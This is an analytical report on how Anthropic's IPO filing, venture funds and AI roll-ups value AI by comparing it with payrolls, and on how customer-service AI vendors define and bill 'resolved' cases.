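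Anthropic's sales are tiny compared with its $40 trillion market estimate. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put the company's third-quarter revenue at about $16.9 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, or 0.17 percent of $40 trillion. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion by the end of the decade, which would be half a percent.

Brunicki replies to the skeptics that professional investors don't use the number. They read it as a kind of mission statement and build their own cash-flow models from the company's contracts, current markets and planned products. He thinks small investors are more likely to take it at face value.

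Cape Fear Advisors published a model of this kind. It calculates a buyer's annual return over ten years at a price of $2 trillion, assuming that after the first year revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. If Anthropic's revenue next year is about $82 billion, the figure projected from the third-quarter slowdown, the buyer earns between 2.2 and 4.5 percent a year, less than from a US government bond. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns between 11.4 and 13.9 percent. The calculation does not use the size of the total market. The actual price in November was below $2 trillion, so buyers would earn more than this in both cases.

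Brunicki is probably right about how professionals work, but their models still depend on the forecast of labor replacement. If Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors pay 20 times profit for its shares, it needs $300 billion of revenue a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. That is less than 1 percent of $40 trillion, but it is an eighth of what all 191 listed technology companies earn. An analyst who forecasts $300 billion has to assume either that Anthropic takes much of it from existing technology companies or that customers pay from another budget, most obviously payroll.

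The price depended heavily on future growth. In October 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom, the 199 internet companies tracked by Morgan Stanley were worth about 21 times their sales. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 50 times its revenue over the previous four quarters, or 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. But it was growing very fast and, unlike most of those companies, was close to making a profit.

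Anthropic also had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS. Almost three-quarters of it came from about 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, including more than half of the Fortune 500. Existing demand therefore explains much more of Anthropic's valuation than it would for a young company with a payroll forecast and no sales. But the revenue reflects what these companies chose to buy and is weak evidence of what their employees wanted.

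### A legal limit on market estimates

American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about the size of a market, at least in clear cases. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* gives the example of Zymergen, a biotechnology company that went public in 2021 on the promise of a transparent film for foldable phone screens. The SEC charged Zymergen with misleading investors about the film's market and likely sales, and imposed a $30 million penalty.

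A company has particular reason to be careful with forecasts in an IPO, because the US law that protects many forecasts by listed companies from shareholder lawsuits doesn't cover IPOs. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

Still, Zymergen is a weak precedent for an estimate like Anthropic's. Zymergen sold one film to one industry, and an investigator could ask phone makers whether they wanted it. A company that counts all the work AI might someday do is estimating an upper limit, and it can truthfully say it never promised to reach it. The SEC could object to invented data, or to a suggestion that Claude can already do work that it can't, but it would have trouble objecting to a broad definition of the market. Companies therefore have a legal reason to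 define their markets by what AI could do in theory, which nobody can check against current orders, and such definitions tend to include whole jobs.

### Warnings about job losses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In his argument about how developers justify their funding, Stout treats warnings like this as a pitch to investors. If he is right, a company has particular reason to repeat them when it lists its stock.

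The warning about job losses and the market estimate are nearly the same forecast. The $40 trillion is the value of knowledge workers' output, and to the extent that Anthropic collects it by replacing people, those people lose their pay. A chief executive who spoke more cautiously about job losses before a share sale would not have withdrawn the forecast, because the prospectus would still contain it as a market estimate. Nor would the caution prove that such warnings deter investors, because securities rules restrict what executives may say in public around an offering, and a company about to list also has to consider regulators, voters and its customers' employees.

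In October 2026, shortly before the filing, Anthropic was still publishing gloomy material about employment, though it was more conditional than Amodei's warning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) describes an economic model with three cases for 2030. The most extreme case assumes rapid progress and adoption. American output reaches $44.4 trillion, the owners of capital receive more of it than workers do, and many knowledge workers have weaker job prospects. In the modest case, output is $34.1 trillion, just 5 percent above the present level. Publishing the modest case as well suggests that Anthropic was not trying only to excite investors, although they could read the extreme case as good news because capital earns more than labor in it.

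### Growth through autonomy

Anthropic's accounts are a better guide than its market estimate to which products investors are likely to reward. Armstrong reports that people who use the company's business subscription without Claude Code, its programming agent, spend less than $75 a month. The top 5 percent of users, who use Claude Code, spend about $1,500.

Claude Code costs $18,000 a year, or $1,500 a month, for each of its heaviest users, and a person is still at the keyboard. This is evidence against the claim that only labor replacement can repay the money going into AI, which assumed that software for helping people sells for far less than $1,000 a month. However, these users are a small minority, and their employers may be hiring fewer colleagues for them. 陆 describes an entrepreneur who had a team of 20 two years ago and now gets more done with two people and a dozen or so agents,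 which pass work to one another as they write code, check it, look things up and run tests. He still assigns the work and inspects the results. The most lucrative form of Claude is therefore between the drafting aid and the agent of the insurance example: a person directs it, but it works alone for long stretches. Anthropic earns at least 20 times as much from such a user as from one without Claude Code, which gives it a commercial reason to lengthen those stretches whatever its investors think.

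Anthropic also tells investors that it will grow by making its own research more autonomous. The company calls this "closing the loop", meaning that Claude does more and more of the work of developing the next Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this effort fails.

The sales figures help explain the urgency. Models released in the six months to September 30 brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue, so a developer that falls one or two releases behind quickly loses most of its income. The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *Anthropic要IPO了，帮大家总结了一下招股书里11个有趣的细节*, used the filing to calculate Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing.

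| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.40 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $0.57 |
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | $0.68 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | $0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $2.08 |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million. It attributes the improvement partly to more efficient training, with Claude playing a growing part in the research, and to models that need less computing to do the same work. This doesn't show how much of the gain came from Claude's research. But Anthropic is telling investors that using autonomous AI internally, as well as selling it, makes the company more profitable.

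Anthropic's account of the dangers is more muted. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in the filing. But Mowshowitz, who has written about AI safety for years and takes the possibility of human extinction seriously, finds that Anthropic mentions that possibility only briefly and treats making AI behave as intended as a fairly ordinary technical problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to give up money for safety. He also reports that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but will take the other steps he calls "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

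His reading is more persuasive than it would be for most documents of this type. Lawyers usually want risk factors to sound as bad as possible, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it disclosed. If Anthropic still described the largest danger mildly, it probably expected investors to dislike a stronger description.

Critics made a similar complaint about the company's conduct. On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its February 2026 decision to drop earlier promises to pause development on its own if necessary. The signers included the computer scientist Judea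 Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have objected for the same reason.

The charge about self-improvement matches the plan that Anthropic presented to investors, but it is harder to say whether investors caused it. Anthropic dropped its promises three months before private investors gave it $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and eight months before it filed to list. That timing is consistent with an effort to attract investors, but also with the reason Anthropic gives for closing the loop, which is that it had become more worried about its rivals. Claude's part in its own development began well before the listing, so public shareholders cannot have started it.

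### Governance against shareholder pressure

Anthropic's founders foresaw that shareholders might press the company to put profit ahead of safety, so they gave it an unusual structure with three main protections.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against the company's stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The directors may therefore forgo profit, but neither the legal form nor the stated purpose specifies when they should.

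Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

The founders also keep control of shareholder votes. Amodei, his sister Daniela and their five co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Activist investors normally buy a large stake, win board seats and push for new managers, but at Anthropic the founders' company could outvote even someone who owned every ordinary share on these matters.

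These protections are limited because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Both groups also own ordinary shares, so unlike the disinterested trustees, they have a large financial stake in the share price. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take charge once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a competent governance body rather than one set up to deal with AI safety.

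The larger limitation is that investors don't need votes to influence a company that needs their money. As of June 30, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments to buy computing at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz and Parekh put them at about $800 billion. If the larger figure is right, the cash and the $81 billion from the listing would cover little more than a quarter of it, and customers or new investors would have to supply the other $590 billion or so.

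Spread evenly over ten years, the $800 billion would come to $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The founders' majority lets them hold back a model they consider unsafe, and no shareholder could remove them for it. But more than 80 percent of revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a long delay would quickly cut sales while computing bills continued. Anthropic would then have to raise money on whatever terms investors offered.

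## Venture funds that measure AI startups against payrolls

Anthropic already had billions of dollars in sales when it measured its market against the world's knowledge work. Venture capital funds make the same comparison for startups with few or no customers. Several funds have published their reasoning in essays for founders. These essays are good evidence of what the funds want to invest in but weak evidence about the market, because funds write them partly to attract companies they might invest in.

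### Selling the work instead of the tool

Sequoia Capital's 2026 essay *Services*, by Julien Bek, divides AI products into two kinds: "A copilot sells the tool. An autopilot sells the work." Professionals buy copilots to get more done, and they take responsibility for the result. Harvey, for example, sells legal software to law firms. An autopilot's customer is whoever would otherwise have hired the professional. Crosby, for example, sells finished nondisclosure agreements to the companies that need them. In insurance, a drafting aid is a copilot, while an agent that settles claims is an autopilot.

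Bek prefers autopilots mainly because more money is available for them. A company might pay $10,000 a year for QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program, and $120,000 for an accountant to close its books. A startup that closes the books can compete for the larger sum. He writes that companies across the economy spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software.

Bek also thinks autopilots are safer from competition. The next version of Claude may include, as a free feature, whatever a copilot does, whereas a company that sells finished work can use the new Claude to do that work more cheaply. But a customer who can get the tool from Claude may soon be able to have Claude close its books too. Bek answers that autopilot companies will collect data on how experts in their field make decisions. He distinguishes "intelligence", which means following rules, however complicated, from "judgement",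 which comes from experience. AI can already do most of the intelligence work alone, and he expects the data to let it take over more of the judgement.

Bek advises founders to start with work that companies already outsource. The customer has a budget for it, is used to buying a result, and can change suppliers without reorganizing its own staff. Later the startup can expand into work that the customer's employees do. Bek therefore defines an autopilot's total addressable market as all spending on labor in its field, including the pay of employees the startup has no immediate plan to replace.

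Bek's list of ten promising fields, which includes claims adjusting at $50 to $80 billion, adds up to between $1.1 and $1.4 trillion a year. The figures are loose, and some cover only the United States. He calls insurance brokerage the largest dollar market on the list and recruitment the largest services market, but gives a higher figure for management consulting than for either. Consulting makes up more than a quarter of the total, although he considers it mostly judgement. In procurement, he wants startups to begin by selling negotiation with small suppliers. That might be a good business, but most large companies don't bother to do this work, so there is no payroll to capture.

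Other funds give different ratios of labor to software. The venture firm General Catalyst compares more than $6 trillion of yearly revenue in American service industries with $370 billion of software, a ratio of 16 to 1. Madrona's *Service as Software* claims that companies spend hundreds of dollars on wages for every dollar of software. Madrona puts the enterprise software market at $900 billion, so even a ratio of 200 to 1 would require $180 trillion of wages, one and a half times the world's entire output. The funds agree, correctly, that labor is a much bigger market than software, but their ratios depend on what they choose to count.

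### Earlier versions of the thesis

Alex Rampell of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument two years before Bek, in *Input Coffee, Output Code* (2024). He observes that most business software replaced filing cabinets but not clerks. A company that moved its personnel records onto a computer still needed as many people in its personnel department. Once software can act on the records by itself, the vendor can charge for the clerk's work as well. Rampell compares $300 billion a year of enterprise software with white-collar pay of "many, many trillions". He counts AI that takes notes in a meeting as a tool, and AI that conducts the meeting as part of the new market.

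Rampell also describes demand for AI that has little to do with replacing anyone. When American mortgage rates fell in 2021, lenders needed more brokers immediately, and the need had passed before many people could have trained. Bek similarly notes that the United States has lost roughly 340,000 accountants in five years while demand for accounting has grown. If an employer buys an AI agent because it can't fill a vacancy, that need is enough to explain the sale, without any pressure from investors.

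Foundation Capital, another venture firm, calls its version "service as software" and values the opportunity at $4.6 trillion. According to the firm's *The AI Hype*, salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources make up $2.3 trillion of this. Much of the rest is outsourced work. The firm goes further than Bek or Rampell by describing AI that "automates the whole job", with no exception for judgement.

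The startup Mechanize claims the largest market. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that they would build simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do jobs, with the aim of automating the whole economy. They measured the opportunity by workers' total pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The worldwide figure is half of world output and includes the pay of nurses and bricklayers, whose work is hard to practice in a virtual office. The company's backers include Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Fortune reported that social media users ridiculed the launch, but the market estimate differs from the venture funds' own mainly in its scale and bluntness.

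In May 2026 David George, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed an AI "job apocalypse" as "unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history", according to Fortune (2026). His main historical example fits Rampell's thesis quite well. In a16z's *The AI job apocalypse is a complete fantasy*, he notes that farming fell from about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century to about 2 percent in 2017, while farm output almost tripled and workers moved to other industries. Tractor makers could still profit by replacing farmhands. Although the two positions seem opposed, George's denial that AI will cause lasting unemployment is compatible with a forecast that AI companies will collect money that now goes to wages.

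### One startup at two prices

An accounting startup shows how much the choice of market can affect a valuation. Suppose its software prepares a company's monthly accounts for an accountant to check. An investor expects it to have 2,000 customers in five years. As in Bek's example, each now spends $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on an accountant. The investor expects the startup to be worth ten times its yearly gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) by then. She wants a return of 30 percent a year, so she divides the future value by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, to get the price she would pay today.

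If the product remains a tool, the startup can charge at most the $10,000 software budget. It might charge half of what the accountant costs once the product can close the books on its own. The finished work would also cost more to provide, because it takes more computing and someone has to deal with the AI's mistakes. The table assumes that each customer costs $2,000 to serve with the tool and $30,000 with the finished work. The last column shows the result if competition lowers the price of the finished work to $36,000.

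| | Software budget | Payroll | Payroll after a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly price per customer | $10,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Yearly cost per customer | $2,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Revenue in year five | $20 million | $120 million | $72 million |
| Gross profit in year five | $16 million | $60 million | $12 million |
| Value in year five | $160 million | $600 million | $120 million |
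| Value today | $43 million | $162 million | $32 million |

Using the payroll forecast, the investor would pay nearly four times as much for the same company on the same day. She would still pay more if she thought the finished-work business was only a third as likely to succeed as the tool. The higher price also commits the founders to taking the accountant out of the process. If they raise money at $162 million and keep the accountant, their company will be worth $43 million and their investors will be disappointed.

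Analysts make this kind of comparison too. In a note on the future of software, PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, expects vendors to move from charging about $1,200 a year per seat to about $10,000 per automated workflow. It calls this an eightfold increase "per unit", but a seat and a workflow are different units. One accountant may handle several workflows, or several people may share one, so revenue per customer could rise by much more or much less than eight times.

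The price war in the last column is the main weakness of the thesis. On these assumptions, finished work is worth less than the tool if the price of the work falls below $38,000, even though that is still almost four times the price of the tool. The startup's costs would probably fall too, since cheaper AI models are one reason its rivals could cut prices. But the wages of the people who correct its mistakes won't fall with them. The commentator Zaruko argues that every AI deployment tends to become a custom project, with the lower margins of a company that manages other firms' computers. Venture funds used to avoid service businesses for this reason.

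A client who buys a result also has no switching costs, according to critics quoted in Trends.vc's *Service as Software*. Its employees haven't learned a program or stored years of work in it, so they lose little if another company closes the books next month. Trends.vc suggests that an AI company could keep clients by accepting financial penalties for errors, since people hire accountants partly to have someone to hold responsible. That might work, but the penalties would add to the company's costs.

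The newsletter writer Linas writes that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. At that rate, a company that stopped employing a $120,000 accountant would spend $3,600 on AI, about a third of its old software budget, and the startup would have earned more by selling the tool. The ratio may not count what companies pay for finished services that use AI, so it could understate an autopilot's revenue. Still, the funds compare wages with software budgets in their essays, and write much less about how much of the wages a vendor could keep once competitors offered the same service.

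### Buying the firms that do the work

A fund that worries about falling prices or reluctant customers can buy the accounting firm itself. A roll-up is a series of purchases that combines many small companies in one industry. In an AI roll-up, the new owner also automates the companies' work and keeps the wider profit margin.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has revenue of $10 million, 80 employees who cost $75,000 each, other costs of $2.5 million and a profit of $1.5 million. A vendor selling it software at $1,200 a seat would earn $96,000 a year. An owner who used AI to do the same work with a quarter fewer staff would gain up to $1.5 million, before the cost of the AI, and double the profit margin to 30 percent. The owner could reach the same margin without layoffs, though still by substituting AI for labor, if the 80 employees could serve about 21 percent more clients.

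General Catalyst has promoted this model more than any other venture firm. In October 2024 it raised about $8 billion and set aside $1.5 billion for its "creation" strategy, according to Fortune (2024). About half of the $1.5 billion was for AI roll-ups, Private Equity Wire reports. General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) argues that those who build the technology capture more value if they also own the businesses that use it. The firm wants companies to double their profit margins, often to 30 or 40 percent, and to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. It calls this the "Rule of 60", after the software industry's Rule of 40, under which growth and profit margin should add up to at least 40. A company reaches 60 only at the top of both ranges, and at the bottom of both it just meets the Rule of 40.

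The table lists some of the companies in the program. Most of the results come from General Catalyst. The sums raised by Long Lake and Eudia come from capitalandclarity's *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups*, and the newer Dwelly figures come from PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026).

| Company | Business | Money or purchases | Reported or expected result |
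|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Customer service | Bought the call-center company PartnerHero | Gross margin of 60–65% or more |
| Dwelly | British rental agencies | Raised $263 million from February to August 2026 | 300 homes per manager, up from about 100 |
| Long Lake | Housing associations and other services | Raised $670 million and bought 18 businesses | Staff 25–30% more productive in housing associations |
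| Titan | IT support | Bought RFA, which serves over 400 financial clients | Could automate up to 30% of client workload |
| Eudia | Legal work | Raised $105 million and bought a legal-services firm | Less client spending on outside law firms |

These are mostly an investor's claims about its own companies. Long Lake also reported $100 million of yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization in under two years, but it had bought 18 businesses that presumably had earnings already, so the total doesn't show what AI added. The Dwelly figure is more informative because it measures how much work each person oversees. The 15,000 properties that Dwelly manages would need 150 managers at 100 homes each, but need 50 at 300 each.

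The purchases have since become larger. Long Lake agreed in May 2026 to buy American Express Global Business Travel, which arranges trips for companies, for about $6.3 billion. It paid 60 percent more than the latest share price, according to Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026). TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA* reported on October 1 that the deal had closed, with money from Long Lake's existing investors, Koch Equity Development and lenders. The travel company's chief executive, Paul Abbott, told clients to expect tools for its agents and travel advisers who work with AI, which sounds more like assistance than labor substitution. But Long Lake has to find extra profit because it paid such a large premium, partly with borrowed money.

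General Catalyst has also extended the model to software companies. It led the latest funding round for Beacon, which buys about one software firm a week (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). In December 2026 it led a $500 million financing for Aries Global, a similar buyer of technology businesses in Europe and North America (Tech.eu, 2026, *Aries Global secures $500M to accelerate AI transformation across B2B technology businesses*).

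Thrive Holdings, which the venture firm Thrive Capital started, is following the same plan in accounting. It was raising about $2 billion from SoftBank, Altimeter and D1 in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms* (2026). Its company Current has bought 48 local accounting firms. OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings and has placed engineers in its companies, where they helped build an agent that processes tax returns. SoftBank has also committed more than $64 billion to OpenAI, and Altimeter and D1 have each backed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

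When one of Thrive's firms adopts OpenAI's agent, the adoption is poor evidence of independent demand. OpenAI owns part of the firm, and many of the same investors own shares in both, so the investor and the buyer are nearly the same party, whereas in most sales of AI they are separate. They may all be right that the agent is useful, but a purchase by an independent accounting firm would at least show that its partners had decided the agent was worth the price.

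The firm's clients may never choose between a person and a machine. PYMNTS reports that the new owners buy these firms to keep their existing customer relationships. A shopkeeper who has used the same accountant for years may find that software has prepared her tax return, though she can go elsewhere if she notices and objects. A tenant in one of Dwelly's buildings has less choice, because the landlord hires the agency. The tenant may still be better off, since General Catalyst says that Dwelly has cut waiting times for repairs by 40 percent. It also says that Crescendo tripled the number of calls resolved at a regional telephone company in its first week, because customers had given up calling a line that was always busy.

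### How much venture money went to AI

AI companies received 86 percent of the money that venture investors put into American companies in the first half of 2026, or $355.9 billion of $412.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Most of it went to a handful of developers. In the first quarter, five companies received $195.6 billion (PitchBook, 2026), or 73 percent of the $267.2 billion total reported in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*.

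These totals count all AI companies together, so they don't show how much went to autonomous agents. Separating out the money for agents would be difficult even with full accounts, because a company like Anthropic sells both assistants and agents that run on the same models. Counts of AI funding also vary with how it is defined. By PitchBook's count, reported in January in SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), AI received more than half of the world's venture funding in 2025. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts the share at a little over a quarter.

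Five venture firms raised 73.1 percent of the new money committed to American venture funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook. If a few firms control most of the money, a thesis they share could affect which companies survive more than it would in a market with hundreds of equal investors. Founders who disagree with the thesis also have fewer other investors to approach.

### Whether startups changed their products

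The number of startups that describe themselves in these terms increased after the funds began to publish the thesis. Garg and Gupta (2025) wrote in *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity*, published by Foundation Capital in July, that thousands of startups had launched in the previous 18 months with agents meant to replace accountants, paralegals and other workers, not to speed up their work. Founders may have been copying what investors funded, as Alchian's account predicts, or founders and investors may have noticed at the same time that AI models had improved.

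Established companies that change direction are more informative, because their earlier product shows what customers were already buying. Bek writes that the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 were copilots and that many would try to become autopilots in 2026. He says Harvey is moving quickly in that direction. Harvey's existing customers probably did not ask for this, because law firms have no interest in helping a software supplier sell legal work directly to their clients. Bek expects copilot companies to hesitate for this reason, and sees an opening for startups that sell finished work from the start. He ends the essay by inviting founders of such startups to contact him.

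Still, he doesn't show that investors caused Harvey's change of direction. Companies that now pay law firms might prefer to pay Harvey a lower price for the same contract, and he attributes the general shift to models that need less supervision than before.

Dwelly explains more clearly how it designs its systems. "We assume AI should be able to do every operational task," the company says, so using a person has to be the exception. A product rule like this would connect a payroll forecast to a system's behavior, and Dwelly's investors expect automation to widen margins. But its founders may have held this assumption about AI before they raised any money.

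The tax agent at Thrive's accounting firms is less autonomous than the thesis requires. Thrive executives report up to 98 percent accuracy in data entry. If that means two entries in a hundred are wrong, a return with 50 entries contains one error on average, so somebody has to check it. An earlier version processed 7,000 returns in a pilot and cut preparation time by a third. That saving is useful to an accountant who remains in charge, and the agent could pay for itself as an assistant.

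Mechanize comes closest to connecting a payroll forecast with how developers train AI. Its simulated workplaces use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. The founders want long tasks with interruptions and unclear goals, because they think agents have to handle these before they can take over most jobs. Other investors have funded the same kind of product. In October 2026 the startup Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for agents, and its backers included Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Training a model in such a workplace teaches it to finish the job rather than help someone else do it. Neither company's announcement shows how much the training changed a model that customers use.

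People may also be doing some of the work that appears to be automated. A customer who pays a startup to close its books can't easily tell whether software or a person did it. Eudia is open about its staff. General Catalyst says that AI can now automate most legal work, and also that Eudia bought a team of more than 300 people to deliver it. A less candid startup could raise money at a valuation based on payrolls while its employees did most of the work. Investors should eventually be able to tell from its gross margin, because people cost more than software, but they expect low margins from a young company and may accept a promise that automation will raise them.

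## Customer-service agents paid per resolved case

A startup that sells finished work has to agree with its clients on when the work is finished. Vendors of customer-service software have had to define this in detail because several of them now charge a fee for each case their AI agent resolves. Under this model, called outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays only when the software reaches a defined result. Here the result is a resolution, meaning a case that the contract treats as closed by the AI. If the agent instead passes the case to a person, which vendors call a handoff or an escalation, the vendor usually earns nothing.

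When a vendor is paid per resolved case, its income depends directly on how often its agent finishes a case without human help. Its engineers can see that they should raise that rate even if they have never heard about a payroll forecast.

Four vendors show the range of terms. Zendesk and Salesforce sell software for human support staff and have added AI agents to it. Fin started in the same business under the name Intercom and later renamed itself after its AI agent. Sierra sells only AI agents. Salesforce bought Fin for $3.6 billion in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*), but Fin still serves its existing customers.

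### What counts as resolved

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out Fin's terms, and Zendesk's help pages set out Zendesk's. Salesforce lists its prices in *Agentforce Pricing*, and its product executive Prasad Raje explained the rules to Martin for the *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* contains no prices because Sierra negotiates the outcomes with each buyer. Zendesk tells buyers to ask its sales staff for prices, but eesel AI, a competitor, gives them in *Understanding Zendesk AI pricing* as $1.50 per resolution bought in advance and $2 for the rest.

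| Vendor | Price of a resolution | If the customer silently leaves | If a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Full fee, if Fin had given an answer | No fee if the customer asks or seems frustrated; $0.99 if the buyer set up the handoff as the last step of a procedure |
| Zendesk | $1.50 to $2 | Full fee after 72 hours, if a language model judges that the agent solved the problem | No fee |
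| Salesforce | $2 | Full fee after two hours, or ten minutes by phone, if there were at least two turns of messages | No fee, unless the customer's last feedback is positive |
| Sierra | Negotiated | Negotiated | No fee "in most cases" |

Suppose a customer of the insurer in the earlier example asks its agent when her check will arrive. The agent says Friday. She asks a follow-up question, gets an answer and closes the window. Fin would charge $0.99, and Salesforce would charge $2 after two hours. Zendesk would wait three days and then have a second language model read the conversation. That model evaluates only the text, so if the check never came, it couldn't detect the failure.

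Salesforce has described its billing rule in two ways. When Salesforce (2026) launched the product, it promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". According to Raje, the charge is waived only if the customer says she is unhappy before she leaves. He told Martin that Salesforce has "no visibility into why" a customer closes the tab. That is true, but Salesforce chose to count these unknown cases as successes.

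Fin's terms have a similar exception. Sher writes that Fin never charges if a customer explicitly asks for a person. But some buyers have the agent collect details before it transfers anyone, and if a customer who asked for a person gives up at that point, Fin records a resolution and charges for it. Fin cancels the fee if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a different billing period, but apparently not if the customer phones instead. eesel AI reports that Zendesk accounts can have 1.3 to 1.6 billed resolutions per customer, because Zendesk treats the same person's chat and email as separate conversations.

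### From seats to resolutions, and partly back

Intercom has not changed Fin's price since 2023, but it has apparently changed what counts as success. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the original fee as 99 cents, due only when a customer confirmed that the answer had worked. Now the fee is also due if the customer simply doesn't reply. According to My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, Intercom began charging for "outcomes" instead of resolutions in late 2025, so that a planned handoff could also earn the fee.

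Zendesk announced its fees for automated resolutions in 2024. Under its earlier rules, a buyer got 5 to 15 free resolutions a month for each human agent and paid for the rest. In the forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one buyer with 14 agents and an allowance of 210 free resolutions complained that Zendesk was counting about 1,300 a month from a bot the buyer had used unchanged for years. The buyer expected to pay at least $10,000 a year more for the same bot, thought many of the resolutions were false, and wanted Zendesk to count only cases where the customer clicked to confirm.

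In May 2026 Zendesk divided cases into three tiers. Of these, it charges only for "verified" resolutions. An "assisted escalation", where the AI helps before a person takes over, is free, and so is a "contained" case, where the customer goes quiet but the second model doesn't confirm success. Zendesk also still charges for seats, which cost $19 to $115 a month on the plans with listed prices in *Pricing for the #1 AI customer service solution*. Macha, a software vendor that tracks Zendesk's prices, estimates that the $115 seat includes $5 a month for resolutions, enough for three.

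Salesforce has changed its pricing more often. It first charged $2 for every conversation, resolved or not. In 2025 it switched to charging 10 cents for each action the agent takes, such as looking up an order, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits*. It also brought back per-employee pricing, with unlimited use for a fixed monthly fee, because it said buyers were afraid of committing to too many credits. In the announcement by Salesforce (2025), the analyst Sheryl Kingstone said that most businesses still preferred licenses. In July 2026 Salesforce added a $2 charge per resolved case. It still lists all of these options.

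The options can produce very different bills. In one of Salesforce's examples, a company gets 600 questions a month about where an order is, and the agent answers each with two actions. Paying per action costs $120. If the company instead paid $2 per resolution and the agent resolved 70 percent of the questions, the bill would be $840. The comparison isn't exact, since the resolution fee also covers some data charges, but a buyer with simple questions would probably spend less by paying per action. At a 70 percent resolution rate, paying per resolution becomes cheaper only when the average case takes more than 14 actions.

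The current price list also separates assistance from labor substitution. The unlimited licenses, which start at $125 a month, are for employees who use AI in their own work, while the resolution fee is for an agent that deals with customers directly.

Outcome-based pricing is spreading, though from a small base. Atlassian's *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* lists a fee of $1, with a language model again deciding what counts. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* names Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems as others offering such models, and expects haggling over definitions. In a survey of 830 companies in early 2026, 18.7 percent used outcome-based pricing, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*

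### The vendor's incentive

Let n be the number of cases in a month, p the fee for a resolution, r the share of cases the vendor counts as resolved, and c the vendor's cost per case. The vendor pays c on every case but collects p only on the resolved ones, so its monthly profit is

n(pr − c)

If Fin handles 10,000 cases, charges $0.99 for each one it resolves, and costs its vendor an assumed $0.20 per case whether or not it resolves it, a resolution rate of 50 percent gives a profit of $2,950. At 60 percent the profit is $3,940, about a third more. A vendor that charged per seat would gain nothing directly from the same improvement, and might lose revenue if the buyer then needed fewer seats.

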